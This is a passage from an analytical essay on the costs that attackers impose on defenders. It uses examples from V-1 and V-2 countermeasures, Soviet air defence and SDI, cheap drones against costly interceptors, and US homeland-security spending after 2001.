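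The last three lines concern diversion. The Allies flew about 5.6 sorties for every V-1, compared with roughly one for every German sortie in the Blitz. But sorties were much easier to spare in 1944, when the Allies had thousands of aircraft, than in 1940, when Britain was short of fighters. The loss figures are hard to check. Sandys said the Allies had lost 450 aircraft and 2,900 airmen in 18 months of attacks on the launching coast, or one airman for every two people the V-1s had killed. Subtracting Bissell's losses from those would leave 99 aircraft with 21 men in each, so Sandys and Bissell must have counted different things. Bissell may have included single-seat fighters chasing V-1s.

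### The V-2 and Antwerp

The Allies could not stop a V-2 once it was in the air. Johnson counts slightly more than 8,600 V-weapons that attacked England. If 7,488 of those were the V-1s that the defenders observed, about 1,100 were V-2s. Each V-2 therefore killed about 2.5 people on average, compared with 0.8 for each V-1. Yet the Allies deployed no gun belt, balloons or fighters to intercept V-2s. This is close to the model's zero-spending case, in which a target buys no defence because none would work. Ranking the two missiles by the guns deployed against them would wrongly put the V-1 first, even though each V-2 killed more people on average.

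The Allies spent heavily on bombing suspected rocket targets before any rocket fell on Britain. The rows in the official appendix add up to 20,126 tons of bombs by 1 September 1944 (the printed total is 21,126), a week before the first V-2 hit London. *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of the British official history, suggests that technical faults delayed the V-2 more than bombing did. At the end of 1943 the rockets were still bursting too early, and one of the German generals responsible could not foresee when operations might begin. Bombing did persuade Hitler to give up launching from bunkers, but crews could also fire the V-2 from a small platform set into a road.

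Estimates of the danger changed greatly in a few weeks. *The Long-Range Rocket* reports that in July 1944 the scientist leading the British investigation could say only that the warhead might weigh three to seven tons. By 10 August he had lowered his estimate to about one ton. On 6 September the Vice-Chiefs of Staff advised that London need no longer expect rocket attacks, because Allied armies were overrunning the likely launching areas. The next evening, according to *Lost In Space*, Sandys announced that the Battle of London was over. A day later a rocket fired from the outskirts of The Hague, which the Germans still held, killed three people in Chiswick.

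Some people on the Allied side made the opposite mistake. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, they believed the whole V-weapon threat was an elaborate hoax to draw bombers away from Germany. The Allies had dropped 35,616 tons of bombs on suspected V-weapon sites before the first V-1 attack. If the sceptics had been right, the hoax would still have made the Allies spend resources on those raids, but that spending would not have been evidence of a real threat.

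The V-2 may also have contributed to Allied losses that a count of bombers would leave out. Johnson argues that Eisenhower approved Market Garden, the failed attempt to seize a route across the Rhine in September 1944, partly because he wanted to overrun rocket sites in the Netherlands. But Johnson accepts that the V-weapons weren't the operation's primary objective, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole failure to the V-2.

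Antwerp shows that the level of defence also depended on who was under attack. Germany aimed about 4,900 V-1s at the port, which the Allied armies needed for supplies. The V-1s killed or wounded 10,145 people there, about two for each missile aimed at the port, compared with 2.3 for each missile fired at Britain, not counting slight injuries in Britain. The Allies gave Antwerp 18,000 troops, 524 guns and up to 1,400 balloons, but no fighters. Eisenhower's headquarters wrote that it would not approach continental defence "from the same political viewpoint" as Britain's. Fighters may also have been less necessary by then, because even without them the defences destroyed 64 per cent of the V-1s that threatened the port.

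### The double agents

The cheapest countermeasure, misleading the Germans about where the V-1s were landing, may have been among the best. The Germans asked their agents in Britain for this information so that they could correct their aim, but British intelligence controlled all of those agents. It had them report mostly on bombs that fell in north-west London, so that the Germans would think they were firing too far and shorten the range.

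Some V-1s carried radio transmitters, which correctly showed that the bombs tended to fall short. Colonel Max Wachtel, who commanded the launching regiment, compared the transmitter data with the agents' reports. His superiors had assured him that the agents were reliable, so he decided that the transmitters must be faulty. A later calculation suggests that casualties might have been 50 per cent higher, or more, if he had believed the transmitters.

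Over the whole V-1 campaign, that would mean another 12,000 people killed or seriously injured, including about 3,000 deaths. The real number was probably lower, because by September half of the air-launched V-1s were landing more than 24 miles from their aiming point, and better reports would hardly have helped crews who missed by that much. But preventing even a tenth of those casualties would be a remarkable result for a few agents' messages.

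The deception prevented some harm but also moved some, which a budget doesn't show. A bomb that fell short of central London could still land on a southern suburb, and Croydon, on the city's southern edge, had the greatest density of hits. The War Cabinet would not approve the plan because it was unwilling to put one district in more danger, even to save more people in another. Sir Findlater Stewart, a senior home-defence official, took responsibility for going ahead, and Churchill approved the plan after returning from a conference.

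The scheme also relied on defences that Britain had already paid for. Air University notes that the deception worked because the German air force could not photograph London from the air, and Allied fighters were presumably a large part of the reason. Crediting the agents with the whole saving would ignore what that protection cost, though using it for the deception added almost nothing to the bill. Someone who judged the V-1 threat by British spending would have seen no sign of the deception, however many lives it saved.

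### What Germany paid

By March 1944 a V-1 took about 350 hours of labour and cost about 4 per cent as much as a V-2. Germany built some 30,000 V-1s, which would have cost about 150 million Reichsmarks at the usual price of 5,090 each. That figure excludes development, launching sites and fuel, and it doesn't account for the harm to the tens of thousands of slave labourers whom Germany forced to build the V-weapons in brutal conditions.

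According to Air University, Germany would have gained more from putting the resources into jet aircraft, proximity fuses or anti-aircraft rockets. Johnson argues that Allied crews met much weaker defences because Hitler's insistence on the V-2 led to the cancellation of Wasserfall, one such anti-aircraft rocket. If so, the weaker defences over Germany offset some of what the Allies spent on Crossbow. The British study's ratio leaves this out because it compares only what each side spent, not what else Germany could have done with the money.

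As in the Allied bombing of Germany, what each side could afford mattered, but this time the attacker was poorer. A cost-exchange ratio of 2.34 would normally look good for the attacker. Air University concludes that the V-1 more than paid for itself economically, but that the Allies could afford the cost and Germany could not. Johnson likewise finds too little evidence that the diversion delayed the end of the war, given how many aircraft the Allies had. Johnson also notes that the attacks came too late to delay the Normandy landings.

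Johnson says that Hitler wanted both to divert Allied resources and to change the course of the war by attacking civilian morale. Germany's spending on the V-2 fits the second aim much better, because the price of one rocket would have bought about 25 V-1s, and the Allies would have had to keep guns and fighters ready to shoot those down.

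## Cold War air defence and modern drones: costs imposed on purpose

Some American strategists in the Cold War wanted the Soviet Union to spend heavily on defence even if no bomb ever fell on it. Making an adversary spend in this way is called cost imposition. In *Applying Cost Imposition Strategies against China*, Ekman, a US Air Force colonel, describes the aim as a "hardship differential", meaning that the adversary's response should hurt the adversary more than the strategy hurts the country that began it. Ekman thinks the strategy can succeed when planners predict that response correctly.

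Predicting the adversary's response matters more in peacetime than it did over Germany, where Allied bombers wrecked oil plants whether or not Germany moved its guns. Bombers that never fight can deter an attack even if the adversary buys no radars, but a strategy of imposing costs achieves nothing unless the adversary responds.

Much of the thinking came from Andrew Marshall, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. He set out the wider idea in a secret report, whose summary is available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). Marshall treated the arms race with the Soviet Union as a long contest in which the United States should assess the competition and clarify its own goals to become a strong competitor. He later moved to the Pentagon, which started a formal Competitive Strategies Initiative in the 1980s.

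Mahnken (2014), in *Cost-Imposing Strategies*, places cost imposition within this family of competitive strategies and applies it to Asia. *Winning The Peace Through Cost Imposition*, the longer Brookings version of Ekman's article, recommends reviving the Pentagon's methods from the 1980s. Ekman says the United States last used cost imposition against the Soviet Union, so much of the case for reviving it depends on whether it worked then.

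The main example is the American bomber force. Balzer (2024) reports that Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus studied long-term trends in Soviet military spending and concluded that the German invasion had left the Soviets predisposed to invest heavily in air defence of their territory. The Soviet Union also had a separate air-defence service with a pre-eminent position in its military. If the Soviets were this willing to spend on air defence, the United States could make them do so by keeping its bombers.

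### Pricing Soviet air defence

*Sino-Soviet Air Defense Capabilities Through Mid-1966* (1961), a US National Intelligence Estimate, took the large scale of the Soviet air defence effort as a sign that Moscow gave it high priority. A later estimate, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, judged that the Soviet strategic defence effort was larger than the American one, both in absolute terms and as a share of the military budget.

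According to the Central Intelligence Agency's *Comparisons of US and Soviet Expenditures for Selected Defense Programs*, the Soviet Union spent the equivalent of more than $40 billion on strategic defence between 1962 and 1969, about 2.7 times as much as the United States. Almost all of this went on stopping aircraft, with $19 billion spent on surface-to-air missiles and $20 billion on interceptor aircraft, radars and control systems.

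CIA analysts estimated these figures by listing the forces they believed the Soviet Union had, then working out what it would cost to build, man and operate the same forces in the United States. According to the CIA's *Soviet and US Defense Activities, 1970-79* (1980), which explains the method, they costed Soviet conscripts at the pay of Americans doing similar jobs, and this pay made up about 35 per cent of the total. Weapons and construction made up about 30 per cent, and operation and maintenance about 20. The analysts thought the total was unlikely to be wrong by more than 10 per cent for the late 1970s, but warned that the error could be much larger for individual items.

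A more basic difficulty is that countries use more of whatever is cheap for them. In the invented example below, a soldier costs $10,000 a year in America and 2,000 roubles a year in the Soviet Union, while a radar costs $200,000 in America and 200,000 roubles in the Soviet Union.

| | Soldiers | Radars | Cost in dollars | Cost in roubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet force | 1,000 | 10 | 12 million | 4 million |
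| American force | 400 | 20 | 8 million | 4.8 million |

The Soviet force costs 50 per cent more than the American one at American prices and 17 per cent less at Soviet prices. Both calculations are valid. They differ because the dollar comparison values Soviet labour at American wages, while the Soviets used a lot of labour because it was cheap. Economists call this discrepancy the index number problem.

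The real difference was smaller. The CIA estimated that Soviet defence as a whole cost about 50 per cent more than American defence in 1979 when measured in dollars, and about 30 per cent more in roubles. Leaving out uniformed personnel reduced the dollar gap only from 50 to 40 per cent, so American wages alone don't explain the gap.

The economist Franklyn Holzman was a leading critic of pricing Soviet forces at American costs, which he thought overstated Soviet military spending. His *Politics, Military Spending, and the National Welfare* (1994) discusses a review that the House intelligence committee commissioned. The reviewers had serious reservations about some of the CIA's methods and thought its estimates were too high, but Holzman thought they had been too lenient with the agency.

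A memorandum from the Department of Defense (1975) argued the opposite, that the dollar method's shortcomings on balance made Soviet military activity look too small. It also said defence probably took 10 to 20 per cent of Soviet national output, when past CIA studies had indicated 6 to 8. The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects*, from 1978, raised the figure to 11 to 12 per cent for every year from 1967 to 1977. The apparent burden on the Soviet economy therefore rose by at least a third because the CIA had revised its estimate, not because Soviet forces had grown.

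For air defence, the choice of currency also affects how expensive weapons look relative to each other. The CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) put that year's investment in the Moscow missile-defence system at 100 million roubles, or $165 million, and investment in interceptor aircraft at 300 million roubles, or $720 million. Investment in interceptors was three times as large as investment in missile defence in roubles, but more than four times as large in dollars. The rouble figures are a better measure of what American bombers made the Soviets give up, because Soviet planners were giving up other Soviet goods. They are still only a rough guide, since officials set Soviet prices and a price might not reflect what a factory could otherwise have made.

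According to the CIA, Soviet strategic defence cost five times as much as American strategic defence in 1970 and 25 times as much in 1979. The rise in this ratio is easy to misread, because the Soviet effort stayed at a high level while the American one shrank. If Soviet spending had been constant, an 80 per cent cut in American spending would account for the whole change.

The CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending in Rubles* shows the Air Defence Forces' share of investment and operating spending falling by about a fifth between 1970 and 1976. Total defence spending grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year, so the amount spent on air defence in roubles would have stayed roughly flat. Air defence remained a heavy burden, but the Soviet Union does not appear to have been driven to spend ever more on it.

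### What the bombers cost

Supporters of the bombers need to compare Soviet spending on air defence with American spending on bombers, and the CIA's percentages for the 1970s allow a rough calculation. If American spending on strategic forces is set at 100, Soviet strategic forces cost about 300 at American prices, and roughly half of that, 150, was for strategic defence. The United States spent about 65 on forces for intercontinental attack, of which around a third, or 22, was for bombers.

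The cost-exchange ratio is therefore 150 ÷ 22, or about 7. At that ratio, the bombers would have cost the Soviets as much as they cost the Americans even if they accounted for only a seventh of Soviet spending on strategic defence.

That result favours the supporters, but it depends on the decade. The United States had already bought its main bomber, the B-52, so 1970s spending leaves out most of the purchase price. The figures also exclude research and the nuclear material in the bombs. Calculating over the bombers' whole life would give a lower ratio. The figure of 7 is more relevant to a government deciding whether to keep old bombers than to one deciding whether to buy new ones.

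In the late 1980s the Air Force planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers. The General Accounting Office, which audits US government spending, estimated the cost at $68.8 billion. Some supporters argued that if the Soviets spent money defending against the B-2, they would have less for missiles and conventional forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Stealth Bomber* (1988) found "scant evidence" for this kind of economic warfare and called it a perennial last refuge of weapons advocates. The Federation's scepticism isn't surprising, since it had campaigned against the nuclear arms race since 1945, but it was right to ask for evidence.

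To match the B-2's cost, the Soviets would have had to spend $68.8 billion more than they were already spending against B-52s, B-1s and cruise missiles. Their air defence spending since the 1950s was irrelevant to that choice. *The real reason for big bombers*, a 1988 comment in the Christian Science Monitor, accepted that the new bombers had probably made the Soviets spend a lot on better radar, but argued that this was hardly a sufficient reason to build them.

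Stealth also complicates the economic argument, because cost imposition works best with a weapon that the other side thinks it can stop at great expense. If the B-2 had been as hard to detect as its admirers hoped, the Soviets would have been in the same position as the earlier city with feeble guns, and might sensibly have spent less on air defence.

Soviet spending in the 1960s fits that pattern. The United States was deploying large numbers of ballistic missiles, which could reach Soviet cities much faster than any bomber. Yet the CIA found that neither country had spent heavily on missile defence, while the Soviet Union had spent about $39 billion on defence against aircraft. An observer who ranked American weapons by how much the Soviets spent to stop them would have put missiles last. This is the same mistake as ranking the V-2 below the V-1.

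### The Soviet Union without American bombers

The reason Marshall and Loftus gave for expecting large Soviet spending on air defence also weakens the case that American bombers caused it. After the German invasion of 1941, the Soviet Union might have defended its skies whatever aircraft the United States kept.

Suppose the Soviet Union spends 100 on air defence and the United States has 500 bombers. Without the bombers, the Soviets might have spent 80, in which case the bombers add 20, or they might have spent 10, in which case the bombers add 90. The total is the same in both cases, and both are consistent with a country deeply afraid of air attack. The United States therefore couldn't work out how much the bombers add, even from a perfectly accurate estimate of the total. It would need to know how Soviet spending changes when the number of bombers changes.

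The CIA thought the Soviets had developed their air defences to counter American and allied bombers. But it also noted that the Soviet Union faced a varied threat, had much more territory to defend than the United States and had possible enemies much closer to its borders. The Soviet Union was about 2.3 times the size of the United States, and in the 1960s it spent 2.7 times as much on strategic defence. Area is a crude guide because no country defends all its territory equally, but the comparison suggests that some of the gap in spending would have remained if the two countries had faced identical bombers.

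Even without American strategic bombers, the Soviets would still have had to think about British bombers, NATO's shorter-range aircraft in Europe and, later, China. The CIA estimated that 10 to 15 per cent of the dollar cost of all Soviet defence, excluding research, was for units whose main mission was against China. It didn't say how many of these were air-defence units.

The air-defence service had its own interest in a large budget. A separate service has generals, schools and factories that depend on it, and the people who run them will usually argue for new interceptors whether or not the enemy adds bombers. The air-defence service's falling share of spending in the 1970s shows that it couldn't get everything it wanted, but it may have had enough influence to prevent the cuts an economist would have expected as missiles took over from bombers.

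President Carter's cancellation of the B-1 bomber in 1977 is a weak test of whether American bomber plans drove Soviet air defence spending. If the link had been close, the CIA might have expected that spending to ease. In January 1980 it instead expected continued growth, because new interceptors and surface-to-air missiles, which the Soviets had presumably been developing for years, were about to enter service. But the United States was also preparing to arm its B-52s with cruise missiles, which are small and hard to shoot down, so the threat to Soviet air defence hadn't simply shrunk. The episode shows only that Soviet plans did not closely follow this one American programme.

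Even if the bombers caused much of the spending, they may not have changed Soviet policy. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* concluded that Soviet leaders had not acted as though cost was a major factor in their military decisions. This strengthens the case for cost imposition as a way to drain an opponent's resources but weakens the case for it as a way to put pressure on its leaders, because leaders who ignore costs are easy to lure into waste and won't make concessions to save money.

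Military investment took about a third of the final output of the Soviet machine-building and metalworking industries, which also made the equipment for civilian factories. Defence took 11 to 12 per cent of Soviet national output throughout the 1970s, while the American share fell from 8 per cent to 5. The same extra spending was therefore probably harder for the Soviets to bear than for the Americans, which is the hardship differential Ekman describes. Nobody has shown how much American bombers added to the Soviet share.

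### The Strategic Defense Initiative

People make a similar claim about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research programme on shooting down ballistic missiles that President Reagan announced in March 1983. This time the United States was developing a defence, and the cost supposedly fell on the attacker, which would have to copy the system or find a way through it. On this view, Soviet leaders realised their economy could not sustain the new arms race, so they made concessions and eventually accepted defeat.

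Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War*, checked that story against Soviet documents. He used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers include official documents and notes on individual weapons programmes.

At first the papers seem to support the story. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two very large research and development programmes. D-20 covered ground-based missile defences, and SK-1000 covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The goal was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed its own multi-layered missile defence.

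But most of the projects already existed. The government had approved the new Moscow missile-defence system in 1978, and work on Skif, a space-based anti-satellite laser, had begun in 1976. SK-1000 included the Mir space station, the Energiya-Buran heavy launcher and almost every other Soviet launcher and satellite programme. Podvig thinks the defence industry probably saw the anti-SDI label as a way to get more reliable funding.

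Adding up everything under the two headings would therefore greatly overstate what SDI cost the Soviet Union. The total would be a kind of gross diversion, and would still include a space station that had no defensive role. The relevant cost is what the Soviets spent on projects they would not otherwise have started, plus the cost of speeding up existing ones.

Some of that spending did occur. The 1985 decisions added new anti-satellite projects, including space mines, and accelerated Skif. Skif's designers had to produce a spacecraft, little more than a mock-up, that could fly in 1986. It flew on 15 May 1987 but failed to reach orbit because of a software error. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

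Soviet experts had doubted the American technology for some time. Soon after Reagan's announcement, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The industry still asked for a matching programme, but the commission's conclusion helped the military find a cheaper answer. In 1987 the government approved two programmes for defeating an American defence. Engineers could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, rotate the missile so a laser heated it less, add decoys, or attack the American satellites directly.

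Podvig describes most of these measures as relatively inexpensive and feasible for Soviet industry. The Soviets never deployed the planned missile countermeasures, because they had designed them for use only if arms control failed or the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences. By 1990 only three of the anti-SDI projects had reached flight tests. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it added substantially to the economic burden of Soviet military spending.

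His evidence is strong on when projects began and how far they got. It is less direct on money, because he infers low cost largely from the projects' age and the fact that most never went beyond paper. A full set of Soviet accounts might reveal expensive research that the papers don't mention. But anyone who still believes that SDI drained the Soviet economy needs to identify the projects that did so. The timing also doesn't fit the usual account, since moving resources to civilian use became prominent in the internal discussions only in about 1988, after the main decisions about SDI.

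The strongest sign that SDI worried Moscow came at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, where the Soviets offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when the United States refused to limit its missile defence. Podvig attributes the withdrawal to concerns other than the expense of an arms race. Soviet leaders believed that neither side could safely cut its missiles while the other was building a defence, and they doubted that they could restrain their own defence industry. The summit is evidence that they cared a great deal about SDI, but not of how much it cost them.

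SDI may even have worked against its supposed purpose, since the Soviets started work on improving their ballistic missiles rather than giving up on them. One of the resulting projects, a gliding warhead, continued after the Soviet collapse, and Russia tested it again in 2004.

### Cheap drones and expensive interceptors

The Soviet Union responded to SDI by seeking cheap ways to defeat an expensive defence. Attackers now apply the same idea on a large scale with drones. Russia has fired large numbers of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, a slow drone with an explosive warhead, at Ukrainian cities. The V-1 was an early weapon of this type. The Houthi movement in Yemen has used drones and missiles against ships in the Red Sea, and Iran has launched both at Israel. Weaker parties can also target an enemy's budget without such weapons, as al-Qaeda did when it spoke of exhausting the United States.

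*Fighting with Numbers*, an article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, claims that the B-1 "plan worked" because it exploited Soviet economic weakness, and suggests that Russia could now use the Shahed drone to impose outsized costs. As the Soviet figures show, the evidence that the B-1 plan worked is poor. The drone argument could still be right, because defenders do fire their interceptors at drones and have to replace them.

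Prices vary with the model, the contract and who is counting, so this example uses invented figures. A drone costs $40,000, and the defender fires one $1 million interceptor at it. The cost-exchange ratio is 1,000,000 ÷ 40,000, or 25. People often conclude from this ratio alone that the defender is losing.

Whether the defender should fire depends on where the drone is going. Suppose a drone has an even chance of hitting its target if the defender doesn't fire, and the interceptor destroys four drones in five.

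| Target of the drone | Harm if it hits | Expected harm without an interceptor | Harm the interceptor prevents | Gain from firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | $1 million | $0.5 million | $0.4 million | −$0.6 million |
| Electrical transformer | $10 million | $5 million | $4 million | $3 million |
| Power station | $100 million | $50 million | $40 million | $39 million |

The ratio is 25 in every row, but firing costs more than it saves when the target is the warehouse and much less than it saves when the target is the power station. Firing breaks even when the target is worth $2.5 million. For a warship defending itself, the harm would include the loss of the ship and everyone aboard, so the price of the interceptor would hardly matter.

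The attacker can reduce the average value of each shot by sending decoys without explosives. If the defender can't tell them from armed drones, and half the drones heading for transformers are decoys, each shot prevents $2 million of harm on average instead of $4 million. That is still more than the $1 million a shot costs. If three-quarters are decoys, the defender only breaks even. Decoys do no damage themselves, so their only effect is to divert the defender's resources.

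An interceptor's price can also be far below what the defender gives up by firing it. Suppose the defender has ten interceptors and will get no more for a month. Ten drones are heading for transformers tonight, and ten ballistic missiles may follow next week. Each missile would do $30 million of expected harm, and an interceptor has an even chance of stopping it. An interceptor kept for a missile would therefore save $15 million, compared with $4 million if it is fired at a drone tonight.

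If the missiles are certain to come, firing at a drone costs the defender $15 million of protection, although the invoice was for $1 million. This is a case where net diversion exceeds gross diversion. If the missiles may not come, the defender should still hold its fire when it thinks their probability is above about 21 per cent. (Below that, 15 times the probability of an attack, plus the $1 million value of an interceptor left over if there isn't one, adds up to less than the $4 million saved tonight.)

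The attacker may gain most from a cheap drone long after the defender has shot it down, when a missile gets through because the launchers are empty. That loss would appear in the records as missile damage, and anyone adding up the cost of the drone campaign would probably leave it out.

More money can't solve the problem quickly if factories can't make interceptors faster. A defender that receives 50 a month can't fire one at each of 1,000 drones. When allies supply the interceptors, as they do for Ukraine, countries that no drone has attacked also run short of missiles they may have wanted to keep for a war of their own.

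The usual remedy is a cheaper countermeasure. Suppose the defender buys small interceptor drones for $20,000 each, and each has an even chance of stopping an attack drone. An interceptor protecting a transformer prevents $2.5 million of harm on average, and the cost-exchange ratio falls to 0.5. The defender can send several at each attack drone and keep the expensive missiles for targets that nothing else can stop. An observer who judged the drone threat by spending per drone would then think it had almost disappeared, although the attacker was launching as many drones as before.

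Shortages can also mislead an observer who judges a threat by defensive spending, as they could over Germany when flak crews ran short of shells. A defender who is running out of missiles will let drones hit warehouses and perhaps transformers, so it may spend little on stopping drones that are doing damage.

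## Counter-terrorism spending after 2001

A defender that runs out of missiles may spend too little on a real threat, but the United States may have spent too much after 11 September 2001, when money was easy to find and people were badly frightened. The hijackers killed almost 3,000 people that day. Gaibulloev and Sandler note in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* that this equals the death toll of all transnational terrorist attacks from the start of 1988 to the end of 2000.

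*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) describes what officials expected after the September 11 attacks. Intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States. Rudy Giuliani, who was mayor of New York at the time, later said that any security expert would have predicted dozens of similar attacks over many years. By 2005 the FBI had not found one true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country. The early budgets are therefore good evidence of officials' fears in 2001 but not of al-Qaeda's capabilities.

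### What the spending would have to prevent

Mueller, a political scientist, and Stewart, an engineer, estimate that by 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks. Federal homeland security accounts for $50 billion of this, intelligence for $15 billion, and state and local governments for $10 billion. The $75 billion excludes private security, airport delays, insurance premiums and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Their total for the decade exceeds $1 trillion when it includes all of these except the wars, along with some other losses.

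To decide whether the $75 billion was worth it, they use a standard formula:

benefit = probability of a successful attack × losses from the attack × reduction in risk

The probability is for a year without the security measures. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the break-even point:

probability = cost ÷ (losses × reduction in risk)

For small attacks the answer comes out far above 1, so it is easier to read as a number of attacks per year.

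They assume that the older measures and a more watchful public remove 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new spending removes another 45 per cent. They consider the second figure generous. Passengers and crew, for example, overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009.

If a typical attack does $100 million of damage, the new spending breaks even at $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45), or about 1,667 attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart describe this as the number of attacks that security would have to stop, which overstates their case. In their formula, 1,667 is the number that would succeed if there were no security at all. The new spending would have to stop 45 per cent of those, or 750 a year ($75 billion ÷ $100 million), which is still about two a day.

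Mueller and Stewart make the distinction clearly in a later article, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014). They also raise their estimate of the damage from a car bomb in Times Square, like the one that failed in 2010, to about $500 million, and credit the new spending with removing 50 per cent of the risk. The break-even point falls to 300 attacks a year, of which the new spending would have to stop 150. The conclusion holds despite the fivefold increase in estimated damage, but the second article doesn't independently confirm the first, since Mueller and Stewart wrote both.

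In the economic model, a city's spending was used to estimate how much harm it must have expected. Mueller and Stewart make the same calculation for counter-terrorism spending after 2001. If officials had weighed costs against harm, they must have expected the new measures to prevent at least $75 billion of harm a year. Mueller and Stewart find that so implausible that they conclude instead that officials never weighed costs against harm.

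In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the Department of Homeland Security's methods. It thought the department's work on natural disasters was near the state of the art, but found no risk analysis good enough to support the department's decisions about terrorism. When government auditors asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department agreed that a study would be useful but said that doing the study would be too much of a burden.

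### Fear and blame

One cause of overspending is what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls "probability neglect." When an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it would be and give little thought to how unlikely it is.

The Department of Homeland Security made a version of this mistake in how it scored potential targets. Mueller and Stewart report that it often rated a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack together out of 80, rated the likelihood of an attack out of 20, and added the two. Suppose a stadium scores 70 for vulnerability and consequences and 0 for likelihood, while a recruiting office scores 30 and 20. The stadium ranks higher, by 70 to 50, even though nobody is going to attack it. Multiplying the scores, as risk analysts normally do, would give the stadium zero.

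Politicians also have a reason to overspend even if they judge the danger correctly. The journalist James Fallows points out that a politician who backs more security can never be proven wrong, because a quiet year can be taken as evidence that the measures worked and an attack as evidence that the country needs more of them. A politician who wants to spend less will get the blame for the next attack. Officials buy too much security because they bear only a tiny part of its cost, whereas a city in the economic model buys too few guns because it bears only part of the harm.

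This pressure may be weaker than politicians think. Britain probably faced a greater threat from terrorists at home than the United States did, yet it spent proportionally less than half as much, and its politicians did not seem to suffer for it. Ronald Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a suicide bomber killed 241 of them in 1983, and won re-election the next year.

Fear is itself a harm, and a government might reasonably pay to reduce it. A study for the department suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice the usual $6–7 million. But even doubling the whole cost of every attack would just halve the break-even number of attacks, from 1,667 a year to about 833.

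### Bin Laden's claim

Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, presented American spending as a victory. In a video released on 29 October 2004, he said that al-Qaeda had spent $500,000 on the September attacks and that America had lost more than $500 billion "in the incident and its aftermath" (ABC News, *Full Transcript of Bin Laden Video*, 2004, US government translation). By his account, each dollar al-Qaeda spent had cost America a million. He called this a policy of "bleeding America to the point of bankruptcy".

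The ratio of a million to one mixes the damage from the attacks with what America spent afterwards, so it isn't a cost-exchange ratio. Mueller and Stewart put the total loss from the attacks at about $200 billion, including lost lives, destroyed buildings and harm to the economy. If both figures are roughly right, some $300 billion of bin Laden's $500 billion total came from the response. His $500,000 also covers only one operation and leaves out al-Qaeda's other spending, including on failed attacks.

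Bin Laden's speech supports the claim that the threat caused the spending, since the United States would almost certainly not have hired tens of thousands of airport screeners if al-Qaeda had never existed. But the speech is not evidence that al-Qaeda could otherwise have done $300 billion of further damage. He boasted that he only had to send two fighters to the far end of the East with a piece of cloth bearing al-Qaeda's name, and American generals would race there. Two men with a flag pose almost no threat, so if the boast was true, the money spent chasing them was evidence of American alarm rather than of al-Qaeda's strength.

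He also weakened his claim to the credit by saying that al-Qaeda was not the only cause of these results and that White House policy had contributed by opening new war fronts to keep corporations busy. A fair account of al-Qaeda's effect would have to exclude anything the government would have done anyway, just as an account of SDI's effect would have to exclude the Soviet space station that Moscow labelled a response to it.

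The United States was never close to bankruptcy. Bin Laden put the American deficit at more than a trillion dollars, but the expected figure for 2003 was $377 billion, according to CBS News. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) reports that the average developed economy can generally withstand terrorism with little effect on growth. The added $75 billion a year was about half a per cent of American national income, a real loss but one the country could bear for a long time.

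### Whether the spending kept the country safe

The best defence of the spending is that it worked. Past losses include only the damage that occurred despite the spending, and they may be low because the government spent so much. The risk of a rare catastrophe could also justify a budget that ordinary attacks do not. In August 2001, anyone who judged the threat of terrorism by past attacks would have badly underestimated it.

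Mueller and Stewart's assumptions allow a partial test, because if all security measures together stop 95 per cent of attacks, 5 per cent still get through. Each row of the table uses the figures from their 2011 article and assumes that attacks of one size alone are common enough to justify the $75 billion.

| Size of attack | Loss per attack | Attacks a year without security | Attacks a year the new spending must stop | Attacks that get through in 12 years |
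|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombing or shooting | $100 million | 1,667 | 750 | 1,000 |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 | 15 | 20 |
| September 2001 | $200 billion | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Nuclear bomb in Manhattan | $5 trillion | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States in the twelve years after September 2001. The terrorists killed 19 Americans. The shooting at Fort Hood in 2009 did about $100 million of damage and the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 about $500 million. The United States had nowhere near a thousand such attacks, or twenty on the scale of the one in London. The count stops before 2016, when a gunman killed 49 people in an Orlando nightclub, but adding several attacks of that size would make little difference.

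It is very hard to justify the spending by small attacks alone, even if security stops far more than 95 per cent of them, as a supporter could argue. If it stopped 99.9 per cent, with the older measures still responsible for half, about 18 would have got through in twelve years, which is still too many.

In the bottom two rows, by contrast, twelve years without an attack would be more likely than not even if attacks were common enough to justify the spending. The chance would be about 60 per cent for attacks like those of 2001 and 98 per cent for a nuclear bomb. Twelve years without an attack are therefore weak evidence that attacks like those of 2001 are too rare to justify the spending, and almost no evidence that a nuclear bomb is.

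Evidence about large attacks has to come from sources other than past losses, such as the plots that police uncovered, which show what terrorists were capable of. Some plotters talked of toppling buildings or bringing down the Brooklyn Bridge, but Mueller and Stewart judge that they were far from capable of doing so. Officials often say they stopped worse plots in secret, but when Dana Priest of the Washington Post asked them for examples, even in general terms, she received none.

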